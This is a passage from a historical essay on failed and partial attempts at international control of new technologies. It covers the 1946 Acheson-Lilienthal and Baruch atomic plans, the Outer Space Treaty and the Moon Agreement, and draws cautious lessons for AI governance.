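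Roosevelt seemed receptive, but Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. In September the two leaders rejected his idea and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet agents were already reporting on the project, so secrecy hid it better from Congress and the American public than from Stalin.

In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years. They also opposed a surprise attack on Japan, because a country that used the weapon without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They suggested a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead. A panel of senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied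 that it could devise no demonstration likely to end the war.

In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted the Soviet government to liberalise its rule in return for atomic information, and he still held to this condition in July 1945. By 11 September he had dropped it. In a memorandum to President Harry Truman, he proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the United States and Britain would promise not to use theirs and would share the peaceful applications of atomic energy. He warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet suspicion.

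The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and some members thought he wanted to give the Russians the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the covenant ill thought-out because it contained no safeguards or punishments. They also suspect that Stimson found it easier to propose because he was retiring and could hope for a legacy at little personal risk.

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. Its twelve members were Canada and the countries on the Security Council.

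### The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme

The American government now needed something to propose. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and supplied many of the ideas. They finished on 16 March 1946, after seven weeks of almost full-time work, and the State Department soon published the result, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

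The consultants rejected the obvious remedy, a ban enforced by inspectors. A country may want uranium for electricity, but a reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Under such a ban, governments could lawfully own the mines and plants, and could get most of the way to a bomb without breaking any rule. Inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with its mines and plants.

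The plan divided atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run all the dangerous ones: mining uranium and thorium, producing bomb-grade material, and making weapons. Countries could still do safe work, such as research with small quantities of material, under the Authority's licence and inspection. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any national uranium mine would be a violation, and no one would have to judge whether the government's stated purpose was true.

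A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, but it would have to do so openly, by sending in troops or expelling the staff. It would then need time to make bombs, which would give other countries warning. The consultants also wanted to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have plants too.

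The scheme therefore covered verification but not punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the consultants intentionally said nothing about enforcement or the Security Council veto. A seizure would have been a signal for the world to act, but the scheme obliged no one to do so.

The consultants' plan also relied on doubtful physics. They hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, so that the fuel would still produce power but would not readily explode. They admitted that a determined country might reverse this. Critics attacked the idea so quickly that Groves convened a group of project scientists to assess it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April. Denaturing has never worked as the consultants hoped. Without it, ordinary power reactors would have been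 classed as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run much of the world's atomic power generation.

The transition to international control was harder still. In its covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), Acheson's committee set out stages for handing over knowledge and property. Even the information needed to discuss the scheme might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial plants and finally explosives. The committee stressed that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the scheme, or even when the Authority opened, and left the date for stopping to a later American decision.

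### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and insisted on shaping the proposal himself. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's largest addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He also wanted a survey of uranium resources at the start, which would have revealed Soviet deposits before the United States gave up anything comparable. He left mining and refining to private industry under inspection, which weakened the original mechanism because inspectors at a lawful mine would again have to find out where the ore went.

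Under both American plans, the United States would give up its bombs only as the last step. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes Baruch's offer as a guarantee to eliminate the entire American stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and countries that had them would destroy them within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law. Two committees, one to exchange information and one to monitor compliance, would work under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

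| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns them | Private industry, with inspection | National control |
| Plants for bomb material | Authority owns them | Authority owns or manages them | National control |
| Punishment | Left open | Set penalties, no veto | Domestic law, veto kept |
| American bombs | Given up late, at no fixed date | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

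Baruch made the veto the main issue in his dispute with Gromyko. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise. For the Soviet government, the veto was also protection against a United Nations in which the United States and its friends held most of the votes.

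### From Bikini to the Soviet test

On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another there. The government had planned the tests before Baruch spoke, and the navy and the air force both wanted to show what the weapon meant for their own futures. A writer in Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper, said the first test had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament.

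On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a civilian commission to run the American programme. The Act also forbade sharing information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, attacked the plan in a private letter to Truman on 23 July. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. The letter leaked in September, and Truman asked Wallace to resign two days later.

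The Soviet position shifted in the autumn. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the veto would still apply.

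Baruch pressed for a decision by the end of the year. In the last days of December, the UN commission approved a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That week, Soviet physicists achieved their first chain reaction in an experimental reactor. The commission's vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Baruch resigned in January 1947, and the plan was dead by early that year, according to a US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *international control*.

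Token talks went on into 1948. In 1947 Oppenheimer, whose ideas had started the process, asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to about 50 in 1948. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and planners. One American war plan had assumed that the American monopoly on the bomb would probably last until 1956. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, close to the estimate Bush and Conant had given in 1944.

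### Four explanations for the failure

Some historians blame American insincerity for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a compromise, since they expected the United States to lead in atomic weapons for decades. One historian has called Baruch's plan an obvious propaganda ploy. The evidence of insincerity is weaker for the consultants, who seem to have believed in their scheme. American officials also had a reason to keep the bomb that did not imply bad faith, because the country was demobilising quickly and they feared the Soviet army in Europe.

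Others think that Stalin had already made the decisive choice. He launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned it, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his own weapons. The recollection is a late one, but the 1946 cables fit it. Stalin and Molotov took great care over wording, and Holloway thinks they aimed to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. The decision of August 1945 shows that an offer had to be worth more to Stalin than a bomb of his own. It does not prove that every offer would have failed, because a government can start a weapons programme and later bargain it away.

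Inspection was a real obstacle for both sides. To reassure the Americans, inspectors would have needed to travel widely through the Soviet Union. That access would have shown American planners where to aim a preventive attack, and it might have weakened a regime that depended on secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied the Americans without the Soviet government seeing it as a threat to its existence. Skobeltsyn expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. Stalin's concession in November did not remove the problem, because an inspectorate cannot check a state that can veto its decisions.

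The order of the stages turned this mistrust into a deadlock. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. If the Soviet Union revealed its mines and plants and the agreement then collapsed, it could not make them secret again, while the United States would still have its bombs. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would keep the knowledge and factories to make more, but it would have no proof that a secret Soviet programme had stopped. Smaller, matched steps might have reduced the risk to each side, but they could not have made the two positions equal, because the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had only information and the option of building bombs later.

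The four explanations reinforce one another. Mistrust made inspection frightening, and the Americans' belief that they had a long lead made it easy for them to refuse a poor agreement. The order of the stages seems the most open to compromise, but neither government tried hard to negotiate it.

### Secrecy and "muddling through"

Zaidi and Dafoe, looking for lessons about powerful new technologies, were impressed by how far the proposals got. The United States had a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in history and offered, at least formally, to give it up. They attribute this progress to the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the scientists.

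But they call much of the support "tenuous and cynical". Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Other supporters hoped to please voters, or to have the Soviet Union be blamed when talks failed. Public support was also weak. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% expected other countries to have it soon.

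Secrecy also damaged the American government's judgment. Groves told officials that the monopoly would last, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium ore. He kept the effort to buy it secret, so few people could question his estimate. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with him, but security rules stopped them from arguing the case widely. In January 1946 military planners drew up a plan for an attack on the Soviet Union that required 196 atomic bombs. The country had about seven at the end of that year, and Truman did not learn how few there were until 1947.

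Zaidi and Dafoe borrow the phrase "muddling through" to describe how officials made policy. Truman picked Baruch to satisfy Congress and soon regretted it. Atomic scientists spent more of 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home than examining the international plans. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better organisation would probably not have produced an agreement, because failure was "overdetermined", with several causes each enough to bring it about.

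Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they rely mainly on American sources and study a single case. Their claim about causes is also stronger than their evidence, since mistrust lies behind most of the obstacles they list, and less mistrust would have weakened several at once. They suggest that the outcome might have changed if, for example, Stalin had died in late 1945 or the two sides had been equal in military strength. Campaigners who now want a similar scheme for AI, as in ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, rely on a precedent that Zaidi and Dafoe consider an imperfect match.

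### Whether a window ever opened

The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme could have succeeded only if the American and Soviet governments were willing at the same time, and no document shows that they ever were. The American government was willing, with conditions, for a few months in early 1946, but the Soviet government never accepted international ownership.

The most likely missed opportunity was in 1944, when Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb project. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a bomb yet, and the Soviet programme was small. Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded, because Roosevelt and Churchill never asked him. He might have accepted the information and built the bomb anyway. Even then, American and British leaders were not behind a true veil of ignorance, since they knew they were far ahead and meant to stay there.

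After Hiroshima the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how long the American lead would last, and this alone could have prevented a bargain. In the earlier model of two rivals dividing a prize, American officials who put their chance of lasting superiority at 90% would demand at least 81% of it. The Soviet government would accept the remaining 19% only if it thought its own chance was below about 44%. Stalin believed he could catch up, or offset the bomb with larger conventional forces. Groves's twenty-year estimate therefore made a bargain harder even before events disproved it, because it led American officials to ask for too much.

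The United States could not impose a settlement either. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one. But the public was tired of war, the country had few bombs, and its planners did not know where the Soviet plants were. Even so, the atomic monopoly made compromise look unnecessary to Americans.

A less ambitious limit, such as a ban on nuclear tests, might have had a better chance. Neither government seriously tried to negotiate a test ban in 1946, though outsiders could have monitored it without owning any mines. No one can know whether Stalin would have signed a ban before the first Soviet test, but he had an obvious reason not to.

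### Civilian control at home

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applied part of the consultants' idea within the United States. It gave the new commission ownership of the plants that produced bomb material and of the material itself. The commission's five members, civilians appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, took over from Groves's organisation on 1 January 1947, with Lilienthal as chairman. A joint committee of Congress had the right to full information about their work.

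An earlier bill would have given the military the larger role it had wanted. Congress could pass the Act without Soviet agreement, and the army, though powerful, answered to the politicians making the decision. Civilian authority lasted in altered form. The armed services gradually gained custody of the weapons during the 1950s, and other agencies replaced the commission in 1975, but the decision to use a nuclear weapon has stayed with the president.

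Civilian control of nuclear weapons limits the generals but does little to limit the president. The legislators of 1946 were worried about soldiers, and they left the power to order a nuclear strike with the president alone. No American law requires a second person to agree before the president gives that order.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

International control returned in a weaker form once several countries had the bomb. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It promotes nuclear power and inspects material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons, but it does not own the world's mines or enrichment plants. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, describes such arrangements as the more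 modest oversight that survived when grander plans failed.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, signed from 1968 and in force from 1970, limited who could have the bomb. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and these five states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

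The American and Soviet governments agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because both already had the weapon and neither wanted more countries to get it. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to give up its chance of a bomb, but under the treaty only countries without nuclear weapons had to do so. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Still, only nine countries have them today, whereas President John Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have them by the 1970s. The treaty deserves part of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own.

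The treaty's weaknesses are largely those the consultants expected of inspection. Members may lawfully enrich uranium and separate plutonium, activities the consultants had classed as dangerous. Iraq joined the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger inspection agreement that gives inspectors access beyond declared sites, but states may choose whether to sign it.

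The consultants had wanted a seizure to serve as an open warning. North Korea gave that kind of warning when it expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. Other governments had nearly four years to act before its first nuclear test, in October 2006, but they did not prevent it.

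## The Outer Space Treaty, 1957 to 1967

The failure of the atomic talks of 1946 shaped how people thought about space after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. According to the historian Stephen Buono's *A Celestial Magna Carta* (2025), many lawyers concluded that governments had acted too late on the bomb. They feared that an arms race in space between the two superpowers would soon become unavoidable too.

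Other lawyers thought rules written early would be bad. Chester Ward, the US Navy's senior lawyer, had written seven months before Sputnik that no legislature could draft a highway code without knowing how cars perform and how people drive them. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, pointed out that no government had objected when Sputnik flew over its territory. Custom was already settling whether satellites could fly over other countries, and he thought a rush to write treaties might provoke conflict.

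Governments ended up between the two camps. They agreed on general principles within a decade and left most of the details for later, and some are still unsettled.

### From Sputnik to the resolutions of 1963

Before Sputnik, the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects, and in August 1957 the Western powers made this part of a disarmament plan. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* recounts that the Soviet Union refused while it was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch its satellite.

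The United Nations General Assembly set up a temporary committee on outer space in December 1958, but the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia boycotted it because Western countries held most of the seats. The permanent Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space replaced it a year later but did not meet until November 1961. From 1962 it worked by consensus, so either superpower could block a decision.

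The model for a space treaty came from Antarctica. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and three of the claims overlapped. In December 1959 these seven and five others, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. No party had to give up a claim, but none could make a new one, and nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. It also lets each of the twelve send observers to any station at any time.

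In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed applying the same principles to outer space. Soviet disarmament plans also provided for the peaceful use of space, but the Soviet government would not accept a separate agreement unless the United States closed the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. The Western powers thought closing them would upset the military balance.

The deadlock broke in 1963. In July 1962 the United States had carried out Starfish Prime, a nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. According to The Space Review, radiation from the explosion damaged or destroyed a third of the satellites in orbit over the following months, including Telstar, which had carried the first live television pictures across the Atlantic. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in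 the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet government then dropped its demand about foreign bases. In September Andrei Gromyko, by now foreign minister, told the General Assembly that his government wanted to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, replied that the United States had no intention of putting any there.

The General Assembly passed three resolutions that prepared the way for the treaty. In December 1961 it commended to states the principles that international law applies in space and that no country may appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body. On 17 October 1963 it called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. On 13 December it adopted a declaration of legal principles, which made states responsible for damage their spacecraft caused and called astronauts "envoys of mankind". In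 February 1961 the Inter-American Bar Association had approved a more ambitious text, the "Magna Carta of Space", which would have banned war in space forever and made celestial bodies the common property of all people. Its main author, a New York lawyer, could not get governments to consider it seriously.

### The drafts of 1966

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as treaties do. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, said that a treaty on the Moon would be needed within a few years. Within weeks, a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American one followed four months later. State Department lawyers began to worry that astronauts would reach the Moon before countries had agreed not to claim territory there.

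President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966. The Soviet Union proposed its own on 30 May, according to Kolosov (1997), who saw the two governments as competing in law and politics as well as in rocketry. Both submitted drafts on 16 June. Goldberg later recalled that when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July, the two sides already agreed on about 80% of the content, because both had borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty and the UN resolutions, sometimes word for word. The working group accepted the article against national appropriation on 2 August (United Nations, 1966).

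The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The Americans accepted the wider scope, which did not interfere with their plans. Two other disputes lasted into the autumn. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to bases on the Moon, much as in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union would allow visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Soviet Union also wanted any country that let one party build a satellite-tracking station on its soil to offer the same to every other party. Countries with American stations, including Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, objected. The Soviet Union gave up its tracking-station demand, and the United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits.

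Poorer countries wanted a stronger treaty. India called the failure to ban conventional weapons in space disastrous. President William Tubman of Liberia proposed halting space exploration for up to ten years, so that human judgment could catch up with knowledge. Brazil had more success when it asked to move a promise that space activities would benefit all countries from the preamble into Article I. The promise became part of the binding text, though nobody defined what it required.

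Dembling (1997) records in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that the committee's 28 members reached agreement on 8 December 1966. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 19 December. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature in their capitals on 27 January 1967. The US Senate consented by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April, and the treaty came into force on 10 October. If serious negotiation began in 1962, it took about five years. It could have taken longer if the two superpowers had not both pressed for the treaty, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

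### The main articles and their gaps

Under Article II, no state may appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A country therefore gains no title to land there by planting a flag, building a base or using the site continuously for a century.

Article IV forbids parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. It sets stricter limits for the Moon and other celestial bodies, which parties must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows soldiers to do scientific work.

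Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities require the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States had wanted to admit companies. The article settled the dispute by allowing companies into space and making their governments responsible for what they do there.

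| Activity | What the treaty forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Stationing them in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space | Missiles that cross space on the way to a target |
| Conventional weapons | Testing them on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Testing or stationing them in orbit |
| Military activity | Bases and manoeuvres on celestial bodies | Spy satellites and other military uses of orbit |
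| Ownership | National claims to territory | Whether a company may own what it mines |

The treaty also does not define where space begins. According to the State Department, the committee was still working on that problem on 30 November 1966, eight days before the agreement.

Article XII allows visits only to stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it gives no right to inspect a satellite in orbit. The treaty creates no inspectorate, court or penalty, so enforcement depends on other governments noticing a breach and responding. Any party may withdraw simply by giving one year's notice, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

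### Why both powers signed

Neither superpower expected to gain much soon from the acts that the treaty banned. A bomb in low orbit can reach a given target only at certain times, follows a path that the enemy can predict and needs a rocket to bring it down. Missiles on land and in submarines could do the same job more accurately and cheaply. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, told senators that the Soviet Union could secretly put a few nuclear weapons into orbit, but that so few would not be a significant threat. The treaty took away nothing that either side was relying on, whereas the 1946 plan for atomic control would have required the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon it badly wanted.

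The treaty also left alone the spy satellites both sides relied on. The Soviet Union had argued that spying from space was unlawful, but dropped the argument in 1963, when its own spy satellites were in service. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured senators that military work in space would continue and probably double, since the United States would need more reconnaissance to watch for violations. Secretary of State Rusk also wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war in Vietnam.

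Both governments could detect some breaches without entering the other's territory. When the United States supported the weapons resolution of October 1963, officials judged that its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. The systems could not show whether a particular satellite carried a warhead. That uncertainty was tolerable because, as Vance argued, one hidden warhead would make little difference, whereas in 1946 a single hidden atomic plant could have given its owner a monopoly.

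The ban on territorial claims was probably easier to agree on because in 1966 neither government could be sure of landing people on the Moon first. Each gained protection against the other's claim by giving up its own. The United States landed in July 1969 and kept the rule. NASA, the American space agency, declared that planting the flag was "not to be construed as a declaration of national appropriation", as Buono describes in another chapter, *Stairway to Heaven?*. But the United States gave up little by keeping the promise, because nobody could yet settle the Moon or profit from it.

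### Bombs in fractional orbit

On 25 January 1967, two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union completed its first fully successful test of the fractional orbital bombardment system. The missile put its warhead on an orbital path, then fired a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit. It could approach the United States over the South Pole, while American warning radars faced north.

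Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, described the system to reporters on 3 November (LBJ Library, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967), less than four weeks after the treaty came into force. He argued that the weapon did not breach Article IV, because it did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed. An adviser on the National Security Council staff warned that accusations the government could not prove would degrade the treaty. The administration treated the weapon as another kind of long-range missile.

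The Soviet tests ended in 1971, and none of the tested missiles had carried a nuclear warhead. Buono cites a Russian military report of 1991 that attributes the programme's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which left little need for a weapon to evade one. The unratified SALT II arms treaty of 1979 banned fractional orbital missiles by name, which shows that the two governments could close the gap when they wanted to. In 2021, according to American officials, China tested a weapon that flew on a similar path.

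### The Moon Agreement and the right to mine

The Soviet Union proposed a further treaty on the Moon in 1971. A compromise text passed the UN committee on 3 July 1979, according to Art Dula, a Houston lawyer who opposed it. The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement that December, and it came into force in 1984 (United Nations 2002). It calls the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties must set up an international regime to govern mining there and share the benefits equitably when mining is about to become feasible.

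Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* describes the campaign against the Moon treaty in the United States. Opponents thought that no company would invest before the rules existed, and that countries that had contributed nothing would claim a share. An annoyed State Department aide replied, "You'll still be able to make a buck off the moon." In 1980 a defender of the treaty argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Moon Treaty* that equitable sharing did not mean equal sharing. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed, although the Soviet Union had originally proposed a treaty. *Launching a Legal Regime*, a student article by Yan (2023), counts Australia as the only party able to operate in space. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024.

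The Moon Agreement is close to the "if-then" agreement that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for space, since its duties on mining begin only when mining becomes practical. It also came early, as nobody was mining the Moon in 1979 and nobody is now. The veil of ignorance did not help much, because everyone knew which few countries had the rockets. The agreement also left the "then" part undefined, so countries could not know what they were promising by signing.

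Without an agreed rule, some governments passed their own laws. In November 2015 the United States began to let its citizens own, transport and sell resources they extract in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but fishers may keep their catch. Critics reply that Article II rules out appropriation "by any other means" and that Article I requires space activities to benefit all countries.

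Yan cites the legal scholar Gershon Hasin, who found that Russia was the only country with a space programme to oppose the American claim, mainly for geopolitical reasons. Russia later declared its own interest in mining. China, which had plans for the Moon, said nothing. Under the international law on treaties, the later practice of the parties can help to establish what a text means, so such silence matters. If enough governments act as though Article II permits mining, it will come to permit mining without a formal amendment. Japan's Article 9 changed in a similar way, although through reinterpretation by a single government.

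The Artemis Accords take the same position on mining. The United States and seven partners signed these non-binding principles in October 2020, and about sixty countries had joined by early 2026. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They may also announce temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. The zones give no ownership, but a company that keeps one around the best ice deposit at the Moon's south pole for thirty years will be hard to tell apart from an owner. Russia and China have not joined and are planning their own lunar station.

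UN members have been preparing a fourth conference on outer space, UNISPACE IV, for 2027. A working group of the UN space committee is due to complete recommended principles on space resources that year. This process is the most likely source of the major new agreement that MacAskill and Moorhouse expected by then, but recommended principles would not be binding. The committee still works by consensus and now has more than a hundred members, so a new binding treaty by 2027 looks unlikely.

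### The veto of April 2024

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. The United States and Japan then brought a resolution to the UN Security Council. It reaffirmed Article IV's ban on placing nuclear weapons in space, and went further than the treaty by urging states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit.

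On 24 April thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for the resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected that the text singled out weapons of mass destruction. Its amendment, backed by China, calling for a ban on all weapons in space had failed with seven votes for and seven against. In May the Council rejected a separate Russian draft by the same vote. The American and Russian positions reflect the choice made in 1966, when the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones.

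The veto did not change the law, and Russia is still a party to the treaty. No government has shown that a nuclear weapon is in orbit. But the episode shows how enforcement could fail, because the obvious place to take a complaint about a breach of Article IV would be the Security Council, where five states can each block any action against themselves.

### Did the treaty ban only what nobody wanted?

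Critics have said since 1966 that the treaty required its parties to give up nothing. The Chicago Tribune observed that no "wars of liberation" were brewing on Jupiter. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. Buono writes that many scholars think the superpowers would never have signed if weapons in space had been practical.

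Much of the record supports the view that the treaty's limits held only where states had little reason to break them. The Soviet Union tested fractional orbital missiles as soon as it saw a use for them, and the United States accepted a reading of the treaty that allowed the tests. Governments wrote space mining laws when companies became serious about mining. The space powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement, the one treaty that might have cost them money. Nearly sixty years without a nuclear weapon in orbit may therefore show only that such weapons were a poor investment.

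Some US military leaders did want to do what the treaty banned. In 1959 the Army drew up a plan for a lunar outpost with twelve soldiers by late 1966, and Air Force leaders hoped for much of the 1960s to station weapons in space. Their civilian superiors doubted the value of these plans, but a government may build a weapon it thinks second-rate because it fears that its rival is building one. If both sides would rather have no bombs in orbit, and each would deploy them only in response to the other, a promise they can partly verify is still useful because it prevents a race that neither wants. Wheeler told senators in 1967 that a treaty would also bring world opinion to bear on any state considering a violation.

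A promise like this works only while countries have little reason to break it, and that may be changing. The arguments of 1967 assumed that an orbiting bomb would be aimed at a city on Earth. When Starfish Prime exploded there were 22 working satellites, and now there are about 10,000, according to The Space Review, supporting services from banking to food supply. A country that depends on satellites less than its enemies do could now gain from breaking Article IV, because a single explosion could disable thousands of satellites. The treaty has 118 parties (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*), but only a few of them could ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the rule depends on their restraint.

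### Harding's use of the treaty for AI

People who want international rules on AI now often cite the treaty as a precedent. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, does so in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). She credits the treaty to Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, who in her view balanced national defence against ideals of international cooperation. She calls AI, like space in the middle of the twentieth century, "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Her main lesson is that political leaders can steer a technology if they choose to. She thinks the United States has another chance to lead, though she saw neither the will nor the capacity for it.

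Simon Chesterman, reviewing the book in *Silicon Sovereigns*, thinks she exaggerates the blankness of the sheet. He also finds space a curious example for an argument about public control, because private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk, also a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. Article VI makes the American government responsible for what Musk's company does in space, but does not give it another company able to do the same work. Chesterman suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better precedent, since these weapons have mostly gone unused and stayed in the hands of states.

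The order of events also counts against an explanation that relies so heavily on presidents. Eisenhower proposed rules for space in 1957 and again in 1960, and the Western powers repeated the offer until 1962, but the Soviet Union refused each time. Kennedy secured the weapons resolution in October 1963 only after the Soviet government had stopped demanding the removal of American bases in return.

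## How long the windows stayed open

The Soviet Union refused a space treaty for six years before helping to write one, while the Japanese cabinet had nine days to accept a constitution. Comparing cases this different requires fixed rules for measuring how long each window stayed open.

In the table below, drafting runs from the day a body began work on a text it could formally propose to the day the wording was final. The next column runs from the same day to the day the rule took legal effect. Historians could defend other choices of the events that opened and closed each window.

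| Case | What opened the window | Drafting | First drafting to binding force | What closed it | Had the power arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Debt, trade disputes and revolt, 1786–87 | 115 days | 13 months | No clear date | No, the text created it |
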